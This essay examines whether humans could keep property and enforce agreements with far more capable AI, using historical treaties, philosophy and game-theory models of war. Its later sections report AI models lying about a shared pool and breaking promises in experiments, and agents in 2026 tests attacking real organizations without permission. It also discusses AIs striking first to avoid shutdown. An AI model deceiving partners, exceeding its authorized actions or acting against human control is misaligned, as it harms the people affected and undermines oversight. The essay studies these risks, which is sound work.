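In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city ruled by mice. The city is unstable because everyone able to change its laws would gain by doing so. Real law has a small-scale parallel. When the hotel owner Leona Helmsley died in 2007, she left $12 million in trust for her dog. The dog did not understand the trust, but trustees managed the money under a court's supervision, so it could not simply disappear. The court cut the trust to $2 million, but the dog kept that much because people like Helmsley had built the legal system to protect their own wishes. Humans who owned property in an economy of AIs would need AIs to have a similar reason to enforce the humans' claims.

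Assadi thinks they would have one, and compares two parties who belong to the same legal system. A man selling ice cream on a beach has none of Amazon's software or legal devices and might not understand them after years of study, but Amazon does not take his cart. Parties with very different abilities can trade at whatever level the simpler one understands, as long as they started out under the same property rules. Filan accepted that this shows most differences in sophistication do not end cooperation, but he did not think it shows that none would. Language and trade separate humans from every other animal, and it would be a strange coincidence if humans had already found every improvement of that size. One candidate is the ability to accurately simulate a possible business partner and see in which of a thousand situations he would cheat.

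Assadi told Filan that another leap of that kind may never come. If it does, some AIs may also fail to make it and fear being robbed after the humans, or humans may find ways to improve themselves enough to take part. Most of these answers are guesses about technology. The comparison with Amazon also involves the wrong kind of gap. Amazon has better tools and organization than the ice-cream seller, but its lawyers are no cleverer than a lawyer he could hire, and the judge can follow both of them. If no human could follow the AI's side of the case, he could not hire a human lawyer able to answer it.

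Filan then described a way people could already act on the fear of being next. Pigs seem to understand not wanting to die, and humans kill them anyway. Someone who expects far more capable AI might spare pigs to set a better example for it. Assadi objected that animals don't follow any such rule themselves, and that most people have never thought about how AI might treat them, whereas later AIs certainly would. Filan answered that even most people who work on AI risk are not vegetarians. This is only an impression, and few of them probably believe their diet will affect what an AI does. Still, it suggests that a party can understand the argument and not act on it if the next, stronger party seems far away.

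### Agreements the weaker side cannot judge

A wider gap strengthens some familiar effects. The stronger side wins with smaller losses, needs the other's work less and has better alternatives to any bargain. A gap in thinking ability can also add new ones, because the weaker side may be unable to judge the terms it accepts, notice when the other side breaks them, or learn the other side's methods.

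People have signed terms they could not judge. In 1840 more than 500 Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi with Britain. Nearly all of them signed a Māori text that a missionary had translated in one night. The English text gave the Crown sovereignty over New Zealand, but the Māori text gave it *kāwanatanga*, or governorship, and promised the chiefs full authority over their lands and villages. Many chiefs would probably have refused the English version. But Māori learned to read both texts and argued from them in petitions and courts, and since 1975 a tribunal has compared the two versions when hearing their claims. They could do this because a Māori lawyer could learn to understand everything in the English text.

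Vincent Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* considers a gap that no amount of study would close. Conitzer, a computer scientist, assumes that the stronger side sincerely tries to do what the weaker side wants, and asks what instructions could make this go well. He imagines humans who serve ants. If the humans find satisfaction in killing anteaters that threaten a colony, they may breed anteaters on huge farms and release them beside the colonies to spear them. The ants would hate this if they understood it, but they have no concept of a farm. Limiting the humans to actions that ants can recognize would prevent the farms, but it would also prevent the humans from treating a deadly fungus. They could still lead infected ants away from the colony, but many colonies would die anyway.

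Human drafters of an agreement with AI would face the same choice. They could restrict the AI to actions they understand and lose much of what it could do for them, or give it more freedom and accept effects they might never be able to identify. In another of Conitzer's stories, a human council tries to work out what the ants would want if they could understand physics, and ends up sending some of them into space at nearly the speed of light. He doubts that the council's question has an answer, because ants that could understand the choice would no longer be the same creatures.

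Conitzer also describes a smaller gap, in which AI knows every subject about as well as a gifted person could know one after a lifetime of study. Humans could still check its proposals with enough effort and help. He finds this unlikely, partly because physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics a century after its discovery. That evidence is weak, since physicists use quantum mechanics with great precision and can readily tell when someone gets it wrong.

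Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, but anyone can confirm that 89 and 97 do. An AI could prove many particular claims to humans this way. Checking that a long agreement contains no trap is much harder, because one has to rule out every harmful way of carrying it out. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the example of an AI that invites humans to help it build a new AI that both sides would trust to enforce their deal. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that humans could neither design such a system themselves nor tell an honest design from one made to cheat them.

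The effect of poor monitoring is easy to calculate with the restaurant owner and the farmer. She makes 100 a week if she pays him and 300 if she cheats. Suppose she cheats by paying in forged banknotes, and he has a probability p of noticing in any given week. She makes 300 every week until he notices, and nothing after that. If V is the value of cheating, then

V = 300 + δ(1 − p)V

which gives V = 300 / (1 − δ(1 − p)). Paying honestly is worth 100 / (1 − δ), as before, and it is at least as good when

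δ ≥ 2 / (2 + p)

| Chance that the farmer notices each week | Lowest discount factor at which she pays honestly |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.95 |
| 1% | 0.995 |
| 0% | None below 1 |

The weaker side does not need to be good at detecting broken promises if the stronger side is patient and values the relationship. Even a 10 percent chance of discovery restrains an owner with a δ of 0.96. Worse tools reduce p, but people can usually raise it again by buying better ones or hiring an expert. A gap in thinking ability could reduce p to zero for some promises, because humans might see everything the AI did and still not recognize it as a breach.

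Several lessons from past treaties depend on the weaker side's ability to understand what the stronger side is doing. John Ross could organize a protest against the Treaty of New Echota because the Cherokees knew what it took from them. The tribes of the Ohio country could unite against the United States because they could see settlers on land that treaties had reserved for them. If nobody notices a breach, outsiders don't learn to distrust the party that committed it. The rule that judges should read a treaty as the tribes would have understood it also assumes that the tribes had some understanding of the matter in dispute. Judges could not use it to decide a dispute about an action for which humans had no concept.

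Other lessons depend only on the stronger side's position and incentives. An AI could sign an agreement with whichever human government was most willing, or let a fixed payment shrink as a share of the economy, whether or not humans understood what was happening. Understanding would help them object, but the Cherokees understood the Treaty of New Echota and still lost their land.

Humans could make sure they understand an agreement with an AI by limiting it to things they can check for themselves. The 1641 border between the Mapuche and the Spanish was a river, so either side could see who had crossed it. But an AI could stay on its side of such a border and still ruin the land across it, for instance by changing the climate. The agreement would need further terms to prevent that, which would be much harder for humans to check.

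## What shared biology and shared culture contributed

If humans can neither check an agreement with an AI nor punish a breach, they depend on its goodwill. David Hume considers a relationship of this kind in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagines creatures who live among humans and can reason, but are so weak in body and mind that they could never make us feel their resentment. Hume thinks the laws of humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice. Our permission would be "the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions," so they would have to hand over whatever we wanted.

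This follows from Hume's view that rules of property exist only because they are useful. If nature supplied everything as freely as air, nobody would bother to divide things into property. If people cared about strangers as much as about themselves, they would not need contracts. The rules lapse in a shipwreck or a starving city, because keeping them no longer helps anyone survive. Justice is useful in the ordinary situation between these extremes, where goods are scarce and people are partial to themselves but can learn the advantage of restraint. Hume adds that justice also requires some equality, because the strong gain nothing from a rule against robbing creatures who can't hit back.

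Thomas Reid attacked this passage too, writing that he would have thought it uncharitable to attribute such a view to Hume if Hume had not stated it himself. In Reid's view, anyone who can resent an injury already has the idea of a wrong, so these creatures could have claims against us. Hume also says justice is useful to the public, but a rule against robbery would be very useful to the creatures, and he can call it useless only by leaving them out of the public. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objects that theories of this type leave out people with severe disabilities, who may be unable to threaten or benefit anyone. A week-old heir can't resist a thief either, but most people would still consider the theft unjust.

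All of this concerns what the strong owe the weak. An AI could owe humans a great deal and still take their property, so we also need to know whether Hume was right about how strong parties behave. Two of his examples complicate his account. In many countries, he writes, men acting together had enough force to keep women from owning anything, but women were commonly able to break up the men's alliance and share in the rights of society. So a weak group can gain from divisions among the strong. He also says that Europeans' superiority over Native Americans tempted them to imagine themselves in the position of the lords, and that they threw off the restraints of both justice and humanity. In this case, the closest historical one to his thought experiment, the strong did not show the gentleness that should have protected the weak.

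### Appeals to common humanity

Some Europeans did appeal to humanity on behalf of conquered peoples, and the Spanish Crown listened. In 1537 Pope Paul III declared that the native peoples of the Americas were true humans and that nobody should take their liberty or property, whether or not they were Christian. In 1550 Emperor Charles V, who was king of Spain, ordered a halt to new conquests while a panel of theologians and jurists in Valladolid considered whether such conquests were just. Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, a scholar of Aristotle, told the panel that the Indians were slaves by nature and that war against them would end human sacrifice and help the missionaries. Bartolomé de las Casas, a Dominican friar who had once held an *encomienda*, read aloud from a Latin treatise for five days. He argued that the Indians governed cities and reasoned as well as other people, and that Christians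 could convert them only by persuasion.

The judges never issued a joint ruling, and the conquests resumed within a few years. In 1573 the Crown told its officials to say "pacification" instead of "conquest." Las Casas had more effect on the New Laws of 1542, which banned further enslavement of Indians and stopped colonists from leaving their *encomiendas* to their heirs. Colonists in Peru rebelled and killed the viceroy who tried to enforce these laws. The Crown withdrew the inheritance rule in 1545 but kept the ban on slavery, with large exceptions on the frontiers. Its officials later freed several thousand people.

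The Crown had its own reasons to limit the colonists' power, though it gave way on the rule they hated most. Las Casas understood those reasons. In 1560 he and another friar told King Philip II that the native lords of Peru would pay 100,000 ducats more than anything the colonists offered him for permanent *encomiendas*. The moral argument seems to have worked mainly by giving the king a respectable reason to do something he already half wanted. People were also slow to apply it to everyone it covered. As a young man, Las Casas himself had suggested importing African slaves to spare the Indians, which he came to regret bitterly.

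British abolition is better evidence that persuasion can overcome self-interest. In 1787 the potter Josiah Wedgwood produced a medallion of a kneeling African in chains with the words "Am I not a man and a brother?" Five years later, about 390,000 people signed petitions against the slave trade. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and ended slavery in most of the empire from 1834. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain gave up slavery because its Caribbean colonies were in economic decline. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that those colonies accounted for a larger share of British trade around 1807 than they had decades earlier. Britain also campaigned against the Atlantic slave trade for sixty years, rescuing people who could offer it very little in return. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that Britain lost about 5,000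 lives in the campaign and nearly 2 percent of its national income a year.

Self-interest still affected how and when abolition happened. An 1806 act cut off much of the slave trade on the grounds that it supplied enemy colonies in wartime. Slave owners received £20 million in compensation, about 40 percent of a year's government spending, while the people they had enslaved got nothing and had to keep working for them, mostly unpaid, until 1838. Enslaved people could also act on their resentment, and tens of thousands revolted in Jamaica at the end of 1831, which made slavery look more expensive to keep. Kaufmann and Pape credit abolition to religious minorities who held the balance of power in a divided Parliament and who worried more about their own nation's sins than about foreigners. Most of these voters gained nothing material from abolition, though, and some paid more for sugar as a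 result.

In his slogan, Wedgwood asked British people to recognize someone of their own kind. Humans could not make this appeal to an AI and would have to rely on a broader principle, such as that it is wrong to rob anyone who can suffer. People have made such appeals for animals with some success. In 1822, for example, Parliament prohibited cruelty to cattle. But cattle still own nothing, as Hume would have expected.

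### Diseases and farmland

Shared biology also did the weaker side enormous harm. Alexander Koch and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the Americas had about 60 million people in 1492 and about 6 million in 1600. Both figures are very uncertain, but historians agree that disease was the largest single cause of the decline. Smallpox and measles could pass from Spaniards to Aztecs because both were human, and they killed far more Aztecs because most Spaniards had caught them as children.

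Suppose, with invented numbers, that epidemics kill 75 of every 100 people, and that war and forced labor then kill 60 percent of the survivors. Ten people remain, a loss of 90 percent. Without the epidemics, the same violence would have killed 60 percent. Attributing the whole 90 percent to the conquerors' choices therefore overstates their effect by half. The real effects are harder to separate, since hunger and forced labor made the epidemics deadlier and the epidemics made conquest easier, as seen in the argument over the conquistadors.

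An AI would not unintentionally carry smallpox into a city, so to that extent the American precedent makes AI look more dangerous than it is. But an AI would also be immune to every human disease, so it could spread one deliberately without risk to itself. The British at Fort Pitt, in what is now Pittsburgh, gave Delaware envoys blankets from their smallpox hospital in 1763, but they had to worry about the disease spreading in their own garrison.

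In West Africa, disease protected the weaker side, but it would not protect humans from an AI. Between 1817 and 1836, nearly half of the British soldiers stationed in Sierra Leone died each year, mostly from malaria and yellow fever, according to the historian Philip Curtin. Europeans conquered little of the African interior until late in the nineteenth century, when quinine had made malaria less deadly to them.

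Shared needs also made people compete for the same land. European farmers wanted temperate, well-watered land for growing wheat and raising cattle, and people already lived there for much the same reasons. An AI doesn't need land to grow food, so it could put its machines in a desert, or perhaps in space. This is another reason to think that human cases overstate the danger, at least while AI has easier places to expand. But settlers also needed breathable air and drinkable water, which limited how much they could damage a country without ruining it for themselves. An AI that stayed in the desert might heat or pollute the rest of the planet without harming itself.

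### Norms learned from human writing

Most of the peoples in these examples shared biology with their conquerors but had very different cultures. AI may differ from us in biology but share our culture, because language models learn from human writing. History only modestly supports the idea that a shared culture protects the weak. When Britain conquered French Canada in 1760, it let the inhabitants keep their property and their Catholic religion, and in 1774 it restored their civil law. Yet from 1755 Britain had deported thousands of Acadians, who were also French Catholics, from Nova Scotia, and it gave their farms to settlers from New England. The Cherokees had a constitution, a newspaper and plantations like those of their neighbors, but they still lost their land.

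Hanson nevertheless expects AIs to think and act roughly like humans. According to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, Hanson reasons that people will design AIs to fit into jobs and social roles that humans have shaped, and that the legal and social pressures that restrain humans will also restrain AIs. Hanson also thinks we should compare future AIs with future humans, whose values he expects to drift far from ours even if nobody builds AI. He regards the special fear of AI as a prejudice against outsiders.

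Assadi already finds the values of most leading AI models much closer to his own than the average person's are, and he cannot think of a politician whose spoken moral reasoning seems to him as good as that of Claude, Anthropic's model. But he doesn't rest his case on shared values. He argues that secure property comes from the need to coordinate and has little to do with human instinct. He cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who described hunter-gatherer bands in which hunters had to hand their catch over to the group, which ridiculed, ostracized and sometimes murdered the stingy. If humans lived for most of their history without anything like modern property rights, an AI does not need human instincts to respect them. It would still need a reason, and Assadi thinks that reason is fear that its own property would be taken next.

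A shared culture might also make it less natural for AIs to side together against humans. One reader of Carlsmith's essay observes that clever people could in principle band together and defeat everyone else, but they don't think of themselves as a group and have little to gain from acting as one. Assadi warns that this could change if humans give AIs no rights. Slaves in Spartacus's revolt crucified a captured Roman citizen, and in 1804 Haiti's first ruler after independence ordered the killing of the French who remained there. These rebels had lived among their masters for years and knew their customs well, but they shared with one another the way they had been treated.

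Carlsmith objects that Hanson moves too quickly from AIs that fit into the human economy to AIs that have human values. He also thinks Hanson assumes that laws protecting humans will still bind AIs once AIs hold most of the hard power. The first objection seems right. A con artist has to know his victims' norms in great detail, and a spy may live by another country's customs for twenty years without coming to care about them. Human writing also teaches conflicting norms. It includes both Sepúlveda's case for natural slavery and Las Casas's reply, and a system trained on both can write convincingly in either style.

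Companies train language models in two main stages, first to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text and then to behave in a certain way. *Social Priors* (2026) compares models that researchers had trained to be either prosocial or antisocial. Each played a trust game, in which it got $10 and chose how much to send to a partner who might send some back. After ten exchanges in which the partner had repaid them, the antisocial models sent $7.30 to an ordinary person but $3.70 to someone described as a user of AI assistants. The prosocial models sent about $8.60 to each. Both kinds sent more than the original model to partners with no record, so the training did not simply raise or lower trust. But the results show that a model's treatment of particular people depends on how it is trained after it has learned from human writing.

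### Mothers and infants

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, suggested a different source of goodwill at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. He said the only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He proposed building something like maternal instincts into AI, but admitted that he did not know how.

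Evolution explains why mothers have these instincts. According to a rule that the biologist William Hamilton published in 1964, a gene for helping a relative tends to spread if

rB > C

where C is the cost to the helper and B the benefit to the relative, both measured in offspring, and r is how closely the two are related. For a mother and her child r is 0.5, so help that costs her 1 is favored if it is worth more than 2 to the child. For an AI and a human r is 0, and no benefit is large enough. Nothing in an AI's origins would therefore produce maternal care for humans by this route. Its makers would have to produce it some other way.

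Giving an AI something like a maternal instinct, as Hinton proposes, may be possible, because the instinct can work without kinship once it exists. People love adopted children. Reed warblers exhaust themselves feeding a cuckoo chick that has pushed their own eggs from the nest, since a gaping mouth and the right begging call are enough to trigger feeding. An AI therefore wouldn't need to be related to us, but its training would have to create a lasting response to human needs. Unlike a mother, who cannot rewrite her own hormones, an AI might later change itself, and the response would have to survive those changes.

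Evolution also made parental care conditional. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy has described how poor mothers in eighteenth-century Europe left huge numbers of babies at foundling homes, where most died. Kinship does not always make fathers kind, either. Under a Virginia law of 1662, a child took its mother's status, so a planter who had a son with an enslaved woman could own him and sell him.

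Even at its best, the relationship between mother and baby that Hinton describes is what Hume called "gentle usage". A good mother takes scissors from her baby without asking, and could, for the baby's own good, take away anything else it has. Humans might live very well under an AI that felt this way about them. But they could not hold it to a contract, and unlike babies, they would not grow up to be its equals.

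### Experiments with power and promises

Nobody can test these ideas on far more capable AI, but researchers have put current language models into games where they hold power over others or make promises. The simplest is the dictator game, which resembles Hume's case because one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2025) tested eight models, all small or already dated, with ten wordings of the task and ten repetitions of each. The models usually split the money equally, whereas human dictators give away about 28 percent on average, according to a review of earlier experiments that the paper cites. When they didn't split the money equally, most of the models tended to give away more than half.

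The models' generosity is less reassuring than it looks. The money was imaginary and they had nothing to spend it on, so they gave up nothing by sharing it. The amount they gave also changed easily with the prompt. Google's model gave away much more when the sum was in "BTC" than when it was in "Bitcoin", and several models became more generous when given a longer set of standing instructions from an AI company.

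The models behaved much worse when they had both power and a reason to use it. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, had four copies of a model share an imaginary pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds. The money left after each round doubled, up to the original $120, but the pool collapsed if it fell below $12. Each dollar a player took was worth a third of a point to that player, and each dollar left in the pool was worth a quarter of a point to every player. Taking a dollar therefore gave a player slightly more immediately, while leaving it gave the group three times as much and helped the pool grow back.

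Across eleven models, the share of runs in which the pool lasted all twelve rounds fell by 34.5 percent when one player, the boss, moved last and saw what the others had taken. It fell by 72.7 percent when the last player was a king who could take everything that was left, and by 87.3 percent when the king could also lie about the size of the pool. Borah analyzed the announcements of six models and found that kings gave a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds. Results varied widely between models. When the king could not lie, the pool survived in all five runs with GPT-4o and in none with the newer GPT-5. Replacing "king" and "peasant" with neutral letters changed little in the two models that Borah checked, so their behavior was probably not just a response to the role names.

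Borah also compares the models with 19 human kings from an earlier experiment, who took $18.16 on average. GPT-4o took $17.40 in its first round and GPT-5 $25.80. But Borah reports that the human peasants left only $13.41 for the king to take from, less than he took, so at least one of these numbers must measure something else. We therefore can't use the comparison to judge whether the models were greedier than people.

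In the same experiments, GPT-4o-mini could work out a sustainable amount to take but did not keep to one when it played. It chose a sustainable amount in all 50 questions of a test about the rules, yet its kings emptied the pool almost at once.

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) found that the threat of fines made some AI models cooperate far more. Five copies of a model each received 20 tokens a round and decided how many to put into a common fund. Without a manager, xAI's Grok 3 contributed something in only 16 percent of cases, but it contributed in every case once a manager could fine it. Alibaba's Qwen Plus rose from 0 to between 56 and 76 percent, though it kept breaking its promises. When punishment became anonymous, most models deceived one another more often. When the manager received a salary, three models that had never made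 private deals started offering them. Grok 3's behavior fits Hume's account, since it cooperated when others could make it feel the effects of their resentment. The account does not fit Claude and GPT-4o, which contributed reliably without a manager.

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents that placed different values on a good treated each other evenly when the difference was small, and switched abruptly to serving themselves when it was large. This is a hint about what happens as two parties grow further apart, but only a loose parallel to a capability gap, because the agents differed in what they wanted rather than in what they could do.

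Two related studies, both co-authored by Conitzer, examine promises. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models the rules of six one-time games, told them what they had publicly announced, and asked what they would do. The models broke the announced promise in 56.6 percent of scenarios. They broke it 72.9 percent of the time when doing so would benefit the model without hurting the group, and 38.4 percent of the time when the group would lose. Their written reasoning mostly did not mention that they were breaking a promise. But the researchers had assigned the promises and told each model to maximize its payout. A person given those instructions might also conclude that the announcement was just part of the game.

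The later study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), removed the first of these problems. Over ten rounds, five agents each wrote a private plan, announced what they would do, and then acted. The results depended heavily on the game.

| Model | A game with few broken announcements | A game with many |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (joint project limited by the least effort) | 96.7% (diners splitting a bill) |
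| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (the same joint project) | 61.9% (someone must volunteer) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (fishing in a shared lake) | 98.6% (a bar that is fun only when less than half full) |

Breaking an announcement sometimes helped everyone. In a game where diners split a bill, each diner does better by ordering the expensive dish, but all do better if everyone orders the cheap one. GPT-5.2 almost always ordered the expensive dish. Llama broke its announcements nearly as often as GPT-5.2, but it announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which left every diner better off. Claude broke every announcement in the first round of this game and only 6 percent in the second, after it had seen the results. In the games with the most broken announcements, the models' private plans had usually included breaking them.

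These rates are little evidence of how often an AI would betray a treaty, since nothing real was at stake and changing the game could make an honest model dishonest. They are evidence against the idea that learning from human text is enough to make a model keep its word. Present systems also lack the continuity that people take for granted when they make promises. A person who promises to return on Friday will normally still exist on Friday and remember the promise. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines AI agents that promise future actions even though they may no longer be running when the time comes.

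### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents being tested for hacking skill went beyond their tests and acted against real organizations without permission. In one incident, OpenAI's agents spent several days breaking into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents coordinated the attack through an unauthorized shared message board. Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a combined six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

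At least one agent refused to take part. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong quotes that agent, which had judged another's activity malicious. So the norm was available to these systems, and it stopped one agent while others carried on. Those others did not decide independently, because they were reading the same messages and probably had very similar training. More of them would add little evidence, as with the treaties of a single empire.

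The other incident happened at AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, which ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with its safeguards against misuse switched off, took the other two. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. In its technical report, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the institute wrote that the attempts failed and that it knows of no real harm.

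*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal post on Planned Obsolescence by one of the attack's investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot and perhaps the last one people will get. The attack is a warning about how companies test and supervise agents, but it is much weaker evidence about far more capable AI. People had set these agents to break into computers, so the tests selected for the behavior that then went too far. Pursuing an assigned goal past its limits is also different from deciding to rob a weaker party. The agents had made no agreement with the organizations they attacked, and they were the weaker side, since humans could switch them off and did. The 112 AISI runs in which agents stayed within their limits are just as hard to interpret, because those agents may have respected the limits or may never have had a reason to cross them.

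## How fast the balance changes

Humans could stop the runaway agents of 2026 because humans were still stronger. An agreement about human property would have to last while that changes, so how long the change takes matters as well as how large it is.

Arguments about speed often confuse three speeds: how fast the balance of power (each side's chance of winning a conflict) changes, how fast each side thinks and acts, and how fast laws, treaties and habits adjust. Power can shift slowly even between parties who decide in seconds, and laws may stay the same when it shifts quickly.

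### Past and present speeds

Japan's power and its legal standing with the West changed at about the same pace. An American squadron arrived in 1853, and by 1858 Japan had signed treaties that let Western consuls try their own citizens in Japan and limited Japan's control of its tariffs. Japan then built a modern army and navy and defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905. Britain agreed in 1894 to give up its courts in Japan five years later, and Japan regained full control of its tariffs in 1911. The military and legal changes each took about fifty years, and the Western powers gave up their treaty privileges without a war over them.

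Nuclear weapons changed the balance much faster. The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, but the main treaty against their spread took effect only in 1970. Property laws can also be slow to change. English women petitioned Parliament in 1856 to let wives keep their own property, but Parliament did not grant most of their request until 1882.

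Nobody can directly measure the balance of power between AI and humans, so the nearest substitutes are measures of what AI systems can do. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. By this measure, GPT-4, released in March 2023, could do tasks of about three and a half minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could do tasks of about twelve hours, a doubling roughly every four and a half months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019. Later estimates from AISI and Anthropic are closer to four months.

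These figures have serious limits. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent, and in May it warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The tasks are mostly software work. Nobody knows how to convert the length of the tasks an AI can handle into its chance of winning a conflict, and a tenfold increase in the first does not mean a tenfold increase in the second. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found in September 2026 that the best score had risen fast but at a roughly steady rate, about 14 points a year since September 2024.

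The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before the release of ChatGPT. In July 2026 the EU postponed the act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported. Even without another delay, the law will have taken more than seven years to go from proposal to full force.

### Why a fast shift can cause war

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided, so there is usually some bargain that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why rational leaders fight anyway. One of his answers is that each side knows things about its own strength that it has reason to hide or exaggerate. Another is the commitment problem, which the restaurant owner faced with the greenhouse. A state that is growing stronger would gladly promise not to exploit its future strength,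 but nobody can hold it to that promise, so its rival may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Fearon points out that the rival may fight to avoid the peace terms it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that several seemingly different causes of war work in this way, and that the danger comes from large, rapid shifts in power. A simple version of the model makes this clear. Suppose two sides divide a pie worth 1 in every period, forever. Either can start a war, which settles the matter for good. The winner takes the whole pie from then on, but the war permanently destroys a share c of it. If p is the rising side's chance of winning and δ is the discount factor, fighting is worth this much to the declining side:

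V = (1 − p)(1 − c) / (1 − δ)

Suppose also that the rising side sets the terms in each period and the declining side can only accept or fight. After power has shifted, the rising side will offer just enough to prevent a war, so the declining side's future will be worth V at the new, higher p. The most the rising side can offer today is the whole pie. If V₀ is the value of fighting now and V₁ the value of fighting next period, the best the declining side can get from peace is 1 + δV₁. It therefore fights if

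V₀ − δV₁ > 1

Let δ be 0.9 and c be 0.2, so that V is 8(1 − p). If the rising side's chance of winning jumps from 0.3 to 0.9 in one period, V falls from 5.6 to 0.8. The left side of the condition is then 5.6 − 0.72 = 4.88. The declining side fights because even the whole pie for one period can't make up for what it is about to lose.

If the same change takes twelve equal steps, V falls only from 5.6 to 5.2 in the first period, and the left side is 5.6 − 4.68 = 0.92. The rising side can now keep the peace by giving up 92 percent of the pie in that period. The share it must give up falls by 4 percentage points in each period after that, so it can always give up enough.

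The declining side still ends up with very little. Its share is 0.92 in the first period, 0.88 in the second and 0.48 in the twelfth. Power then stops shifting, and with no further decline to compensate for, the rising side gives the declining side only 0.08 in every later period. If p had stayed at 0.3, the declining side would have received 0.56 in every period. Slow change lowers the risk of war but doesn't protect the declining side's share. It can also mislead the declining side, because humans who received most of the gains from AI while they could still shut it down might mistake their large share for a sign of goodwill.

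Fearon's model also has the rising side make the offers, though he treats the losses from war as a fixed amount, not a share of what is being divided. In Powell's model of preventive war, the declining side makes the offers. With the numbers above, that side would end up with 0.28 a period, because whoever makes the offers keeps the 0.2 that a war would have destroyed. A single jump would still cause war and twelve steps would still avoid it, but the minimum number of equal steps needed to avoid war would fall from ten to five.

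*Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2015) finds that relatively slow but persistent shifts can also cause war. In Powell's version, for example, a single step of 0.15 would not cause a war, but a declining side that expects four such steps will fight at the start.

A more patient declining side gives more weight to the bad terms it will face later, so the shift must be slower to keep the peace. When the rising side sets the terms, the numbers are as follows:

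| Declining side's discount factor | Fewest equal steps from 0.3 to 0.9 that avoid war |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 21 |
| 0.99 | 108 |

The model assumes that each side acts as a unit and that both know how p will change. A declining side that doesn't see the jump coming will not fight, and will get at most 1.72 in total instead of the 5.6 it could have had by fighting. The model also keeps the pie the same size, but AI might make it much larger. Suppose the pie grows tenfold at the moment of the jump, and humans can have that growth only by leaving the AI in place. Accepting the jump could then be worth 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2 to them, more than the 5.6 from fighting. But their small share of the larger pie would not help them buy land or anything else that did not grow with it.

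### Japan in 1904 and America after 1945

In early 1904 Russia had nearly finished a railway across Siberia that would let it move troops to the Pacific much faster. Trains could not yet run around Lake Baikal, so troops and supplies had to cross the lake. Japan attacked in February. Fearon reports that at a council a few days earlier, Japan's chief of staff had put the chance of victory at fifty-fifty if the attack began immediately. Japan appears to have fought before its chances got worse. But Fearon uses the war to illustrate hidden information, because Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, and Japan could not have convinced them otherwise without giving away its plans. The war fits both explanations, so it supports each only moderately.

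The American nuclear monopoly is a harder test. U.S. intelligence agencies expected a Soviet bomb, most likely in 1953, and some Americans wanted to attack before the Soviet Union had a nuclear arsenal. The United States never did, and in 1950 President Truman publicly rejected preventive war. Powell's model is consistent with this. In 1947 the United States had only about 13 bombs, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe, so a war would have been very destructive and hard to win. The United States also expected to remain strong enough to refuse Soviet demands. But it is easy to choose values of p and c after the fact that fit whatever happened, and the model leaves out the moral revulsion American leaders expressed at preventive war.

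### Humans as the declining side

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein, who co-wrote the proposal on AI rights with Salib, applies these ideas to AI. He gives three reasons to expect a power shift: more data and computing power reliably improve AI systems, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AIs may increasingly improve themselves. Humans would be the declining side, and for them fighting might mean shutting the AIs down while they still could. AIs that foresaw this would have a reason to strike first.

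Goldstein limits his argument to AIs about as powerful as humans. He thinks bargaining models stop being interesting when one side is overwhelmingly stronger, because that side then loses almost nothing by fighting. The models can therefore help us think about the transition, but they are little help in predicting how far more capable AI would behave once it was securely in charge.

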